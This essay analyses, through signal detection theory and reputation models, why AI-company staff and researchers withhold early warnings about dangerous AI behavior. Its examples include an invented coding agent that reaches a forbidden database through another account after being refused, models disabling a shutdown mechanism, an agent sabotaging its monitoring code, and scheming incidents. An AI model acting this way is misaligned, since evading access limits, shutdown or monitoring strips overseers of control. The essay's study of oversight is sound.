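# How penalties for false alarms suppress early warnings about dangerous AI behavior

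## The question and the terms it needs

People who build or study AI systems sometimes see signs of danger before anyone can tell whether the danger is real. They can warn a manager, a regulator or the public straight away, or wait for better evidence. Someone whose warning proves mistaken may lose standing, a promotion or a job. If people stand to lose more from a mistaken warning than they would gain from a correct one, those with a reasonable suspicion have a motive to keep it to themselves, and some real dangers will stay hidden for longer than they should. The size of this effect is uncertain, and researchers have studied it far more among hospital staff and corporate whistleblowers than in AI companies. Where there is no penalty for false alarms, listeners may receive so many poor warnings that they stop believing any, and this problem deserves the same attention.

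In an invented case, an engineer at an AI company is reading the log of a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself. A colleague had told the agent to speed up a nightly data job, and company rules barred the agent from one database. According to the log, the agent requested access to that database, was refused, and eleven minutes later read it through an old script that runs under a different account. The agent may have been looking for a way around the restriction, or it may have accidentally triggered a bug that makes the script switch accounts whenever a login fails. The engineer thinks the bug is far more likely and puts the chance of deliberate evasion at 5%.

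A *warner* is anyone who raises a safety concern. The engineer is a potential warner, and the choice of whether to report the log has four possible outcomes.

| | The agent was evading the restriction | The script had a bug |
|---|---|---|
| **The engineer warns** | *Correct warning.* The company pays for an investigation and a fix. Users escape the harm, and the engineer may earn some credit. | *False alarm.* Colleagues lose the hours they spend checking, a release may slip, and the engineer may lose standing. |
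| **The engineer stays silent** | *Miss.* Users and the public bear the harm, perhaps much later. The engineer often pays nothing, because nobody else knows what the log held. | *Correct silence.* Nobody pays, and nobody learns that there was a decision to make. |

A false alarm has consequences for the engineer and a few colleagues within days, and everyone involved knows who raised it, while the harm from a miss falls mostly on strangers. An engineer who weighs only personal gains and losses will therefore tend to demand more evidence before speaking than the public would want. A person's *warning threshold* is the probability of danger above which they choose to warn. It rises with the *penalty ratio*, which is the warner's loss from a false alarm divided by their gain from giving a correct warning instead of staying silent.

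Real logs can be just as ambiguous. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who investigate alarming model behavior, discusses whether a company should sound the alarm when it catches its model deleting oversight code, and lists ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have benign explanations. In one of them, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to. Investigators traced this to confusion over which instruction took priority, and the behavior disappeared once they told the models to prioritize the shutdown instruction over the problems. The researchers chose the ten cases to show that benign explanations are common, so the engineer cannot use them to estimate how often an alarming log is harmless.

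An event can be harmful even when the motive behind it was harmless. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a coding agent that has put a bug into the code that monitors it. The agent might be scheming, meaning that it is covertly pursuing goals of its own, or it might be confused or have made an error. All three cases need a response, but not the same one. The wording of the engineer's report therefore matters. "The agent read a database it was barred from" is true whatever the agent's motive, while "the agent is trying to escape our controls" is probably false.

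### Sound warnings that do not come true

If the engineer's 5% is exactly right, the warning will look wrong 19 times in 20. In Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy warns of a wolf at just that probability. The villagers find no wolf and decide that he is an alarmist, and on the third day, when the wolf does come, they stay in bed. Three independent warnings of a 5% danger will all be false alarms 86% of the time, and twenty will all be false alarms 36% of the time. A short run of false alarms is therefore very weak evidence against someone who said 5%, though it would be strong evidence against someone who said 90%.

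Whether such a warning is worth giving depends on the stakes. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* gives the example that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. The essay also notes that the boy in the original fable was lying. People now accuse someone of crying wolf for openly worrying about anything that later turned out fine, which lumps honest warners together with liars.

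The important distinction is between unreasonable warnings and reasonable ones that did not come true. A warning is unreasonable if the evidence available at the time did not support it, or if the warner did not believe it. People can make this kind of distinction. *How online misinformation works* (2025), a chapter on reputation and communication, reports that lies and honest mistakes affect a speaker's reputation differently, and that confident speakers gain more reputation when they are right and lose more when they are wrong. But the outcome alone does not show whether a warning was reasonable, because the predicted harm usually doesn't happen after either a careless guess or a careful 5% estimate.

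The form of the warning makes the line harder or easier to see. A commenter on Woods's parable distinguishes a boy who announces every day that there is a 5% chance of a wolf from a boy who shouts that there *is* a wolf whenever the chance passes 5%. Villagers who panic at the first boy's forecast have misunderstood it, but it is hard to blame villagers who start ignoring the second boy's shouting, as most people ignore car alarms. A warning that works may also prevent the danger it described, and so look like a false alarm afterwards. *Outcome bias* is psychologists' term for judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. A *reasonable-belief standard* addresses the same difficulty in law by protecting a warner who had reasonable grounds, even if the warning proves wrong.

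### Penalty, retaliation and the cost of checking

Discussions of why people stay silent often run together three costs that work quite differently:

- The *penalty* is the reputation a warner loses because the warning proved mistaken.
- *Retaliation* is punishment by an employer or colleagues for having spoken, whether or not the warning was correct.
- The *checking cost* is what the listener spends in time, money and delay to find out whether the warning is true.

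The expected penalty for a false alarm shrinks as the evidence improves. An engineer who is nearly certain has little to fear from it, so its main effect should be to delay warnings. Retaliation also falls on people whose warnings are correct, so someone who expects it may stay silent even when sure. A warning that is safe to give can still fail if checking it takes so much work that nobody follows it up.

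*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) separates these costs in a mathematical model of Britain's National Health Service. Reporting always has a personal cost for the whistleblower, who also receives a benefit if management upholds the report or a punishment if management declines it. Colleagues who backed a declined report lose reputation. Management bears the cost of investigating, which Ercole assumes would exceed the expected benefit if every report were investigated. In this model, protecting the whistleblower's employment can increase the number of reports without changing the rate at which management upholds them, because it doesn't make colleagues more willing to corroborate.

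The punishment in Ercole's model depends on management's verdict, so a true report that management wrongly rejects brings the whistleblower the same punishment as a false one. The same would hold for the engineer, who has to guess both whether the agent was evading the restriction and whether anyone else will agree.

With AI systems, agreement can take a lot of work to reach. Investigators need the full record of the session and a copy of the files as they stood, and even then they may be unable to replay what happened if the agent was using live outside services. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes the work as so labor-intensive that a large number of false positives would make it infeasible. Sometimes a careful inquiry still leaves the main question open. In *Model Incrimination*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, researchers established that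 a model called Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because it favored actions that required less effort. They found no evidence that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes, but confounding factors limited their confidence that it had no such belief. A warning about that model would therefore not fit cleanly into any of the four boxes.

The burden that false alarms place on listeners also limits how many a warner can usefully raise. One reader of the cry-wolf essay points out that a wolf attack may do the shepherd a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, but do the neighbors only ten times as much. A twentieth false alarm can then be worthwhile for the shepherd but not for the neighbors, who ignore the next one.

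Evidence on what people fear does not fit neatly into these categories. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, most of whom had at some point kept a concern from a supervisor. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, also titled *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, 30% mentioned fear of a negative label, 27.5% fear of damaging relationships, 25% a sense that speaking would be futile, and 22.5% fear of retaliation or punishment. The labels were "troublemaker", "tattletale" and "complainer", which a person can earn even when the concern is correct, so the 30% figure does not specifically measure fear of being wrong.

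Other research comes closer to the penalty for false alarms. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) studied the beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. Leaderonomics' *Self-Censorship* lists among them the belief that one needs solid data or a solution before saying anything. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people expect others to see them as alarmist, and to hold them responsible for wasted resources, if a danger they warned about does not occur.

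### Who warns about AI

Company employees are usually the first people able to notice a problem, and they have the most to lose. An employee who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company, is a *whistleblower*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report violations of the law, and the risks in question were not yet illegal. Some employees go to the press instead. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources.

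The consequences employees expect can be hard to classify. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who anticipated "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using official channels. If those consequences would also follow a correct report, they are retaliation in the sense used above, however mild. Even the reason for a dismissal can be disputed. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it described as mishandling sensitive information, but one of them believed they were fired for putting safety first, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

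Outside researchers include academics and independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI company cannot fire them, but they depend on companies for access to unreleased models and internal records, and their influence depends on a reputation for being right. A false alarm could reduce both their access and their influence.

Companies are also warners when they tell the public about dangerous behavior in their own models. Anthropic, for example, has said it is setting up a process to regularly publish findings about its models' behavior beyond those in its system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Such disclosures can alarm customers and invite regulation, risks that a competitor avoids by staying quiet. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, including 21 from Anthropic's system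 cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Reading these counts as a safety ranking would penalize Anthropic for its disclosures.

### Counting the warnings nobody gave

*Underreporting* is the share of cases that people should have reported but did not. It is hard to measure because a withheld warning usually leaves no trace. Suppose a company receives 30 internal safety reports in a year. Underreporting was 25% if 40 cases deserved a report, but 90% if 300 did. A rise to 60 reports the next year could mean that there was more danger or that people were more willing to report it. A study therefore needs a count of the dangers that does not depend on anyone's decision to report them.

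For AI, such counts are only beginning to appear. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations and agent sessions that users had shared on the social network X, and identified 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold, which suggests that increased discussion doesn't fully explain the rise. The count has the advantage of not depending on what AI companies choose to disclose, but it misses incidents that users don't notice or don't post, and anything that happens inside a laboratory. According to the study, nobody was monitoring such incidents across all AI models as of April 2026.

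METR acknowledges that its list may leave out much more severe incidents that companies caught but did not report, or did not catch at all. The two cases need different remedies. An incident that nobody caught is a failure of monitoring. Only the first kind is a miss, which requires that someone had evidence and said nothing.

Asking people about their silence is easier than counting dangers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Fear of an industry blacklist (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%) were prominent reasons. The 82% is a share of people, so it does not measure underreporting, which is a share of cases. It also does not show how many of the concerns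 were sound or how many were about safety. Several silent people may have had the same problem in mind. In the 2003 interviews, 26 of the 34 employees who had felt unable to speak thought that colleagues also knew of the issue.

Collections of whistleblower stories have the opposite problem, because they include only people who spoke up. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, compiled by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, documents six named cases and 16 anonymous reports. It shows how speaking up harmed these people.

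Signal detection theory and models of reputation can predict how much a given penalty should suppress warnings. Experiments can test whether people blame those who raise false alarms, and whether expecting blame makes people withhold warnings. Hospital and drug-safety records can provide independent counts of harm to compare with the reports. Whistleblower cases and events at AI companies can show what penalties warners faced. Trials of remedies can show whether reducing those penalties leads to more warnings and whether listeners still believe them.

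## How payoffs set the threshold for warning

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions made on ambiguous evidence. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists later applied it to perception, memory and medical diagnosis. It separates the quality of the evidence from the amount of evidence a person demands before saying yes. A penalty for false alarms raises the amount demanded, and the theory predicts how many warnings a given penalty should suppress. In experiments, people respond to payoffs in the predicted direction, but much less than predicted.

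### Two curves and a cutoff

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, introduce the theory with a simplified example about glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. Healthy eyes in the example have pressures between 0 and 40 units, and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A reading of 45 must come from a diseased eye and a reading of 5 from a healthy one, but anything from 10 to 40 could come from either. A doctor who relies on pressure alone has to choose a cutoff, say 30, and treat every eye at or above it as diseased. Because the ranges overlap, any cutoff will miss some diseased eyes, flag some healthy ones, or both. Lowering the cutoff catches more glaucoma but alarms more healthy patients, and raising it does the reverse.

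The engineer with the suspicious log is in a similar position. If someone scored every suspicious log by how much it looked like deliberate evasion, the scores of the harmless logs would form one bell curve and those of the dangerous logs another, centered further to the right. *Discriminability*, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the scores don't help distinguish dangerous logs from harmless ones. A randomly chosen dangerous log will look more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 76% of the time if d′ is 1, and 92% of the time if d′ is 2.

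Moving the cutoff does not change d′. Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for a radiologist who reads mammograms. If the radiologist orders further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, she might catch 80% of cancers and alarm 20% of healthy women. At a 2% threshold, she might catch 95% and alarm 50%. Converting each pair of percentages into standard deviations on a normal curve and subtracting gives a d′ of about 1.7 at the 5% threshold and 1.6 at the 2% threshold, so she reads the images about equally well at both. At the lower threshold, she catches 15 more of every 100 cancers and alarms 30 more of every 100 healthy women. Whether that is a good trade depends on what each outcome is worth.

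### The rule for when to warn

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *b* be what the warner gains from a correct warning compared with staying silent, and *c* what the warner loses from a false alarm compared with staying silent. A warning then brings *b* with probability *p* and costs *c* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth giving if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to:

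*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

The right-hand side is the warning threshold. It depends only on the penalty ratio, *c*/*b*, so doubling both the gain and the loss does not change it. A ratio of one-ninth gives a threshold of 10%, a ratio of 1 gives 50%, and a ratio of 3 gives 75%. For the engineer who puts the chance of evasion at 5%, warning is worthwhile only if the gain from being right is more than 19 times the loss from being wrong.

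Thresholds this low are common where a miss can kill. *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* considers patients who may have a blood clot in the lungs but are allergic to the dye used in the definitive test. Many physicians say they would start treatment if the chance of a clot were only 5 to 10%. By the formula, those physicians judge the benefit of treating a real clot to be 9 to 19 times the harm of treating a patient without one.

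The gain *b* is measured against staying silent, so it includes both the credit for a correct warning and the blame the warner avoids by speaking up. The avoided blame counts only if the silence would have been discovered. Suppose an engineer loses 3 units of reputation for a false alarm, gains 1 for a correct warning, and loses 8 if caught ignoring a real danger. The threshold then depends on how often silence is discovered, even though the penalty for a false alarm stays the same. If silence is always discovered, *b* is 1 + 8 = 9 and the threshold is 3/12, or 25%. If it is discovered one time in four, *b* is 3 and the threshold is 50%. If it is never discovered, *b* is 1 and the threshold is 75%.

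An engineer who alone has read a log is close to the last case. Retaliation for correct warnings lowers *b* further and can make it negative. A purely self-interested person would then not warn, however likely the danger.

### Adding the base rate

The probability *p* combines how common real dangers are with how suspicious the particular case looks. Call the share of suspicious cases that are truly dangerous the *base rate*, π. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the danger were real than if the case were harmless. Bayes' rule says that the odds of danger after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Warning is worthwhile when the final odds exceed *c*/*b*, which means when the likelihood ratio exceeds:

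β = [(1 − π)/π] · (*c*/*b*)

The same rule can be stated as the strength of evidence needed for a warning. If the two bell curves have the same width, the best cutoff lies (ln β)/d′ standard deviations above the midpoint between their peaks, where ln is the natural logarithm. An equivalent formula appears in Lynn and Barrett (2014), *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, a tutorial on using the theory to model good decisions. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the rarity of danger and the penalty ratio shift the cutoff by separate amounts, and *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* notes that these shifts add together.

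### A thousand suspicious cases

Suppose staff at an AI company come across 1,000 suspicious cases, 100 of them dangerous, and d′ is 2. If the harmless curve peaks at 0, the dangerous curve peaks at 2, and the midpoint is 1. Since harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, β is 9 times the penalty ratio.

If a correct warning does society nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm, then β is 9 × 1/9 = 1, its logarithm is 0, and the cutoff sits midway between the two peaks. The cutoff is one standard deviation below the dangerous peak, so staff report 84 of the 100 dangerous cases. It is also one standard deviation above the harmless peak, so about 16% of the 900 harmless cases produce warnings, which makes 143 false alarms.

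Now suppose the person deciding would lose as much from a false alarm as they would gain from a correct warning. β rises to 9, its logarithm is 2.20, and half of that is 1.10, so the cutoff rises to 2.10. Staff now report only 46 dangers and raise 16 false alarms. If the penalty is three times the gain, β is 27 and the cutoff is 2.65, so staff report 26 dangers and raise 4 false alarms.

The table repeats the calculation for weaker evidence, with d′ equal to 1.

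| Penalty ratio | Warning threshold | Dangers reported (d′ = 2) | False alarms (d′ = 2) | Dangers reported (d′ = 1) | False alarms (d′ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 (society's view) | 10% | 84 | 143 | 69 | 278 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 16 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 75% | 26 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With d′ at 2, society would want to hear about 227 of the 1,000 cases: 84 dangers and 143 harmless cases that looked dangerous enough to mention. Warners with a penalty ratio of 1 report 62 of those 227, so underreporting is 73%. At a ratio of 3 they report 30, and underreporting is 87%. Compared with what society would want, a ratio of 1 avoids 127 false alarms but misses 38 real dangers. At nine units per danger and one per false alarm, society gives up about 342 units of benefit to save 127.

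### Why weak evidence goes first

When d′ falls from 2 (the left side of the table) to 1 (the right side), the number of dangers reported under society's payoffs drops from 84 to 69. For someone with a penalty ratio of 1, it drops from 46 to between 4 and 5, and for someone with a ratio of 3, it drops from 26 to almost none.

A typical dangerous case, one whose score falls at the peak of the dangerous curve, shows why. That score raises the probability of danger from 10% to 45% when d′ is 2, but only to about 15% when d′ is 1. A 15% chance is still enough for society to want a warning, but a person who needs 50% will say nothing. When the evidence is this weak, only very unusual cases reach 50%.

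Early evidence about a new danger is usually weak, so a penalty for false alarms should suppress early warnings most. If the engineer reports only after colleagues have spent a month reproducing the behavior and ruling out the bug, the company loses a month in which it could have responded.

Weak evidence pushes the best cutoff further in whichever direction the payoffs and base rate already point, so it can make people more willing to warn or less. In Lynn and Barrett's example, people walking barefoot through a cluttered room slow down when the lights are dim. The number of obstacles and the pain of stepping on one are unchanged, but people can no longer tell obstacles from clear floor, and missing one hurts. If the benefit of a correct warning about AI were far more than nine times the harm of a false alarm, β would fall below 1, and poor evidence would be a reason for society to want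 more warnings.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Lynn and Barrett reanalyzed an experiment in which participants earned points for judging whether faces were angry. In one condition, with 75 participants, angry faces were rare, which calls for caution about saying "angry". Participants who were worse at telling the faces apart were more cautious (a correlation of −0.48 between discriminability and caution). In the other condition, with 67 participants, missing an angry face carried a large penalty. Participants who were worse at the task tended to say "angry" more readily, though the relationship was weaker (0.26). Participants varied widely in how well they adjusted.

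### Alarms that are nearly always right

In the example, where d′ is 2, only 37% of the warnings given under society's payoffs are correct. The share rises to 74% at a penalty ratio of 1 and 88% at a ratio of 3. A manager who sees only the warnings would think the group with a ratio of 3 had the best judgment, although it reports fewer than a third as many dangers as the group under society's payoffs.

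Judging staff on all their decisions, including decisions to stay silent, doesn't help. Staff who use society's threshold are right in 84% of the 1,000 cases, while those who use a 50% threshold are right in 93%. Staff who never warn are right in 90%, because most suspicious cases are harmless. An organization that rewards people for how often they are right will therefore reward most of them for staying silent.

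However, excellent evidence also produces a high success rate, so a high rate alone does not prove there is a problem. If d′ were 4, staff using society's threshold would report 98 of the 100 dangers with only about 20 false alarms, and 83% of their warnings would be correct. Somebody has to find out how many dangers went unreported, as researchers have tried to do in hospitals, to tell an organization with excellent evidence from one whose staff are afraid to speak.

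The example also doesn't show that more false alarms are always better, because it assumes that the 143rd false alarm does society as much harm as the first. If listeners start to ignore warnings, each extra false alarm does more harm than the one before, and society's own threshold should be higher than 10%.

### How far people adjust in experiments

The calculations so far assume that people move their cutoff as far as the payoffs warrant. Psychologists have tested this since the early days of the theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 textbook, and have repeatedly found that people move it too little. They set it too low when the best cutoff is high and too high when the best cutoff is low. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, call this "sluggish beta" and describe it as a robust finding.

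A recent experiment suggests how large the shortfall is. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) briefly showed 319 online participants two squares, one containing 100 dots and the other 85, and asked which held more. In some trials, a correct answer earned three points if it was one side and one point if it was the other. To earn the most points, a participant should choose the one-point side only when at least 75% sure of it. Depending on the condition, that called for a median shift of 0.67 to 0.74 standard deviations from the neutral cutoff. The median shift participants made was 0.19 to 0.30, or roughly 30 to 40% of the distance.

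The same people adjusted much more, about 70 to 80% of the way, when the researchers told them that one side was three times as likely to hold more dots. The hint was right in only 66% of trials, not the 75% it implied, but participants received no feedback that would have revealed this. Lynn and Barrett, citing earlier experiments by Corey Bohil and Todd Maddox, also report that people adapt more easily to base rates than to payoffs.

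One explanation is that people like to be right. Adjusting to a base rate makes them right more often, but adjusting to lopsided payoffs means making more mistakes to earn more reward. In the face experiment, when misses were heavily penalized, participants who said "angry" more readily earned more points but gave fewer correct answers. On this account, people compromise between the cutoff that earns the most points and the one that is most accurate.

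Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, tested a different possibility, that people set the best cutoff for their own distorted view of the odds and the money. They had participants choose between lotteries, to measure how each person weighed probabilities and rewards, and then gave them a visual detection task. Even after allowing for each person's weights, cutoffs were far from the best ones. A better predictor was how steeply a person's subjective expected gain rose as the cutoff moved away from neutral. People seem to shift their cutoff further when they expect to gain more from shifting it.

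People can set warning thresholds poorly even when they know the payoffs. Botzer and colleagues had 72 engineering students set the threshold of an alarm for faulty products. All of them knew how common faults were and what each outcome was worth, but their thresholds were still not optimal. Those who also learned how likely a product was to be faulty when the alarm sounded, and when it did not, came closest. Botzer and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Lehto and others, in which people adjusted a threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

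### What sluggish adjustment does to the prediction

Suppose warners adjust fully to how rare danger is but make only a third of the adjustment their payoffs call for, roughly as in the dots experiment. The number of dangers they report out of 100 then changes as follows.

| Penalty ratio | Full adjustment (d′ = 2) | One-third adjustment (d′ = 2) | Full adjustment (d′ = 1) | One-third adjustment (d′ = 1) |
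|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 84 | 61 | 69 | 17 |
| 1 | 46 | 46 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 26 | 39 | 0.3 | 2 |

A penalty three times the gain now leaves 39 dangers reported, compared with 26 in the simple model, so it does less damage. But sluggishness also reduces reporting by people with good incentives. Someone whose personal payoffs match society's should report 84 dangers but reports only 61, because wanting to be right moves their threshold toward 50%. With weak evidence, they report 17 instead of 69.

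Sluggish adjustment therefore makes penalties matter less, but it doesn't eliminate underreporting. Removing a penalty should also help less than the model suggests. Cutting the ratio from 3 to one-ninth raises the number of reported dangers by 22 in this version, compared with 58 under full adjustment. Telling people plainly that a 10% suspicion is worth reporting might do more than changing their incentives, since they could use that threshold instead of their own sense of when they are likely to be right.

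The corrected figures are still rough, and the experiments support the direction of the effect better than any particular number. If the rarity of danger also restrains people only three-quarters as much as it should, they report about 50 dangers at a penalty ratio of 3 and 71 at a ratio of one-ninth. The dots experiment also differs from an office. Its participants played for small bonuses, never lost points for a wrong answer, and had to choose a side on every trial, whereas an engineer can do nothing. If Ackermann and Landy are right that people adjust more when more seems to be at stake, an engineer who fears for their career may adjust by much more than a third.

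### What the model leaves out

The simplest version of the model offers only two choices, to warn or to stay silent, but most people with a suspicion can also investigate further. Medicine has a standard way to handle this third option. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) replaces the single threshold with two. Below the lower threshold, a doctor should withhold treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without further tests, and between the two, the doctor should test. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of treatment.

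With this option, engineers only delay some of the warnings that the payoff model predicts they would withhold. Suppose the probability of danger is 10% and the engineer can run independent checks, each of which takes a week and gives the right answer 90% of the time. One positive result raises the probability to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%. An engineer with a 10% threshold can warn today, while one with a 75% threshold needs at least two weeks, and both checks will come back positive for only 81% of real dangers. The delay may be harmless if the suspicious AI model is in a test environment, but not if customers are already using it.

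The model also treats each case as a separate decision by one person who knows the payoffs. In practice, a warner has to guess the penalty for a false alarm, and someone who has seen one colleague humiliated may greatly overestimate it. When several people have the same evidence, each may leave the warning to the others. Some people care about the public as well as themselves, which raises *b* and lowers their threshold, so the example is pessimistic in assuming a self-interested warner.

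Finally, the model takes *c* as given. A second false alarm may bring a much larger penalty than the first, and the same mistake may ruin a newcomer but barely affect a respected expert. The penalty depends on what listeners conclude about the person who made the mistake.

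## How reputation punishes mistaken warners

A manager who can't follow an engineer's technical reasoning can still notice whether the engineer turns out to be right. People who read evidence well are right more often, so it is reasonable to think a little less of someone who makes a mistake. In economic models of this effect, advisers withhold warnings even when everyone reasons correctly and nobody holds a grudge. A false alarm in these models can damage an adviser's reputation up to three times as much as a correct warning improves it.

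### Why advisers lean toward what listeners expect

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) describes an expert who sees private evidence and reports on it to an evaluator. "Cheap talk" means that sending a message carries no penalty in itself. The evaluator later learns the truth, compares it with the report and revises their opinion of the expert's ability. The expert cares only about that opinion.

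In the simplest version, the evidence points to one of two answers. An expert of ability *t*, between 0 and 1, gets evidence that points to the right answer with probability (1 + *t*)/2, so when *t* = 0 the evidence is no better than a coin flip. Nobody knows the expert's *t*, but everyone knows the average, *t̄*. The expert can report honestly only if the probability of danger, before anyone sees the evidence, lies between (1 − *t̄*)/2 and (1 + *t̄*)/2.

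If *t̄* is 0.6, the evidence is right 80% of the time and the limits are 20% and 80%. If 10% of suspicious logs are dangerous, alarming evidence raises the probability of danger from 10% to 31%. An expert who sees that evidence will look wrong 69% of the time if they warn, but only 31% of the time if they call the log harmless. The expert therefore calls every log harmless. Among 1,000 suspicious logs, the evidence would be alarming for 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. A society with a 10% threshold would want to hear about all 260, but the expert doesn't warn about any of them.

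At the 20% limit, alarming evidence raises the probability of danger to exactly 50%. That is the warning threshold for a penalty ratio of 1, which applies in this model because an expert loses as much reputation for a mistaken warning as for a mistaken reassurance. The wish to look competent is therefore enough to raise the threshold from 10% to 50%, even without any prejudice against warnings.

Real evidence varies in strength, and when it does, complete honesty is almost never possible. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples, experts want to shade their reports toward what listeners already expect, because an extreme prediction looks too much like the product of noise. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), an earlier version of the theory, found that an expert can credibly convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. For example, an engineer could credibly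 convey that a log is worse than it looks, but not whether the chance of evasion is 15% or 60%.

Experts who know how good they are may instead exaggerate. Able people tend to hold more extreme beliefs, so if listeners take stated beliefs at face value, exaggerating can make an expert look able. Concern for reputation can therefore produce overstated warnings too.

### How distrust makes the penalty lopsided

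Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory with 94 participants. A "reporter" saw the outer shell of a ball, which was blue or orange, and reported its color to an "evaluator", who then saw the ball's hidden core. Half the time, the ball came from an informative urn, where shell and core always matched. Otherwise, the shell gave no clue to the core. The evaluator rated from 0 to 100 how likely the urn was to be informative, and the reporter earned more for a higher rating. Most cores were blue, so reporting an orange shell was like giving a warning. Reporters could call an orange shell blue to hide it, but could not call a blue shell orange.

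An evaluator who hears "orange" and then sees a blue core knows that the urn was uninformative. After hearing "blue" and seeing an orange core, the evaluator can't be sure, because a well-informed reporter may have seen orange and hidden it. The more hiding evaluators suspect, the more often they give a wrong "blue" the benefit of the doubt. The formulas in the paper imply these penalties:

| What evaluators believe about reporters who see orange | Penalty ratio | Warning threshold |
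|---|---|---|
| All of them report it | 1 | 50% |
| Half of them report it | 2.1 | 68% |
| None of them report it | 3 | 75% |

The belief feeds itself. If listeners expect people to keep bad signs quiet, silence becomes safer than speaking, and more people keep quiet.

In their actual ratings, the evaluators also penalized false alarms more than they rewarded correct warnings. When 60% of cores were blue, they gave an average of 15 for a wrong "orange" and 54 for a correct "blue", so a false alarm lowered the reporter's rating by 39 points. They gave 59 for a correct "orange" and 35 for a wrong "blue", so a correct warning raised the rating by only about 23. The penalty ratio was therefore 1.7, compared with 1.4 when 80% of cores were blue.

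In the 60% condition, reporters planned to be honest only 49% of the time, even though an orange shell meant a two-in-three chance of an orange core and honesty paid slightly more than hiding the shell. Replacing the human evaluators with computerized ones that always trusted the reporter raised that share by 17 percentage points. In the 80% condition, reporters planned to be honest 37% of the time, and trusting evaluators made no difference, because even with an orange shell, an orange core was less likely than not.

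About 30% of the reporters were mostly honest in both conditions, even where it cost them money, so people hide less than the theory predicts. The experiment was more favorable to warners than most workplaces in one respect, because evaluators always saw the core and could catch every miss.

### Keeping quiet together

Several people often see signs of the same danger, and the first report affects what the others are willing to say. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers worried about their reputation can rationally copy one another's investments and ignore what they know themselves. The model assumes that able managers see parts of the same truth, while poor ones see unrelated noise. Two managers who agree therefore look more able than if they had disagreed, even if both prove wrong. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, a set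 of lecture slides on the model, calls this effect "share the blame".

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the model, showed that people can herd even when their evidence is independent. Imagine four reviewers who examine an AI model one after another. Each has separate evidence that is right 80% of the time, and all start by believing there is a 40% chance of danger. The first reviewer's evidence is reassuring, so the reviewer calls the AI model safe, which lowers the chance of danger to 14%. The second reviewer's evidence is alarming and raises the chance back to 40%. Danger is still less likely than not, so the second reviewer also calls the AI model safe.

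The third reviewer learns nothing from the second's verdict, since the second would have called the model safe whatever the evidence showed. The third and fourth reviewers therefore face the same choice as the second. If all three later reviewers saw alarming evidence, the four findings together would put the chance of danger at 91%, but every reviewer would have called the model safe. Pooling the findings would reveal less if the reviewers had read the same log, because their evidence would overlap.

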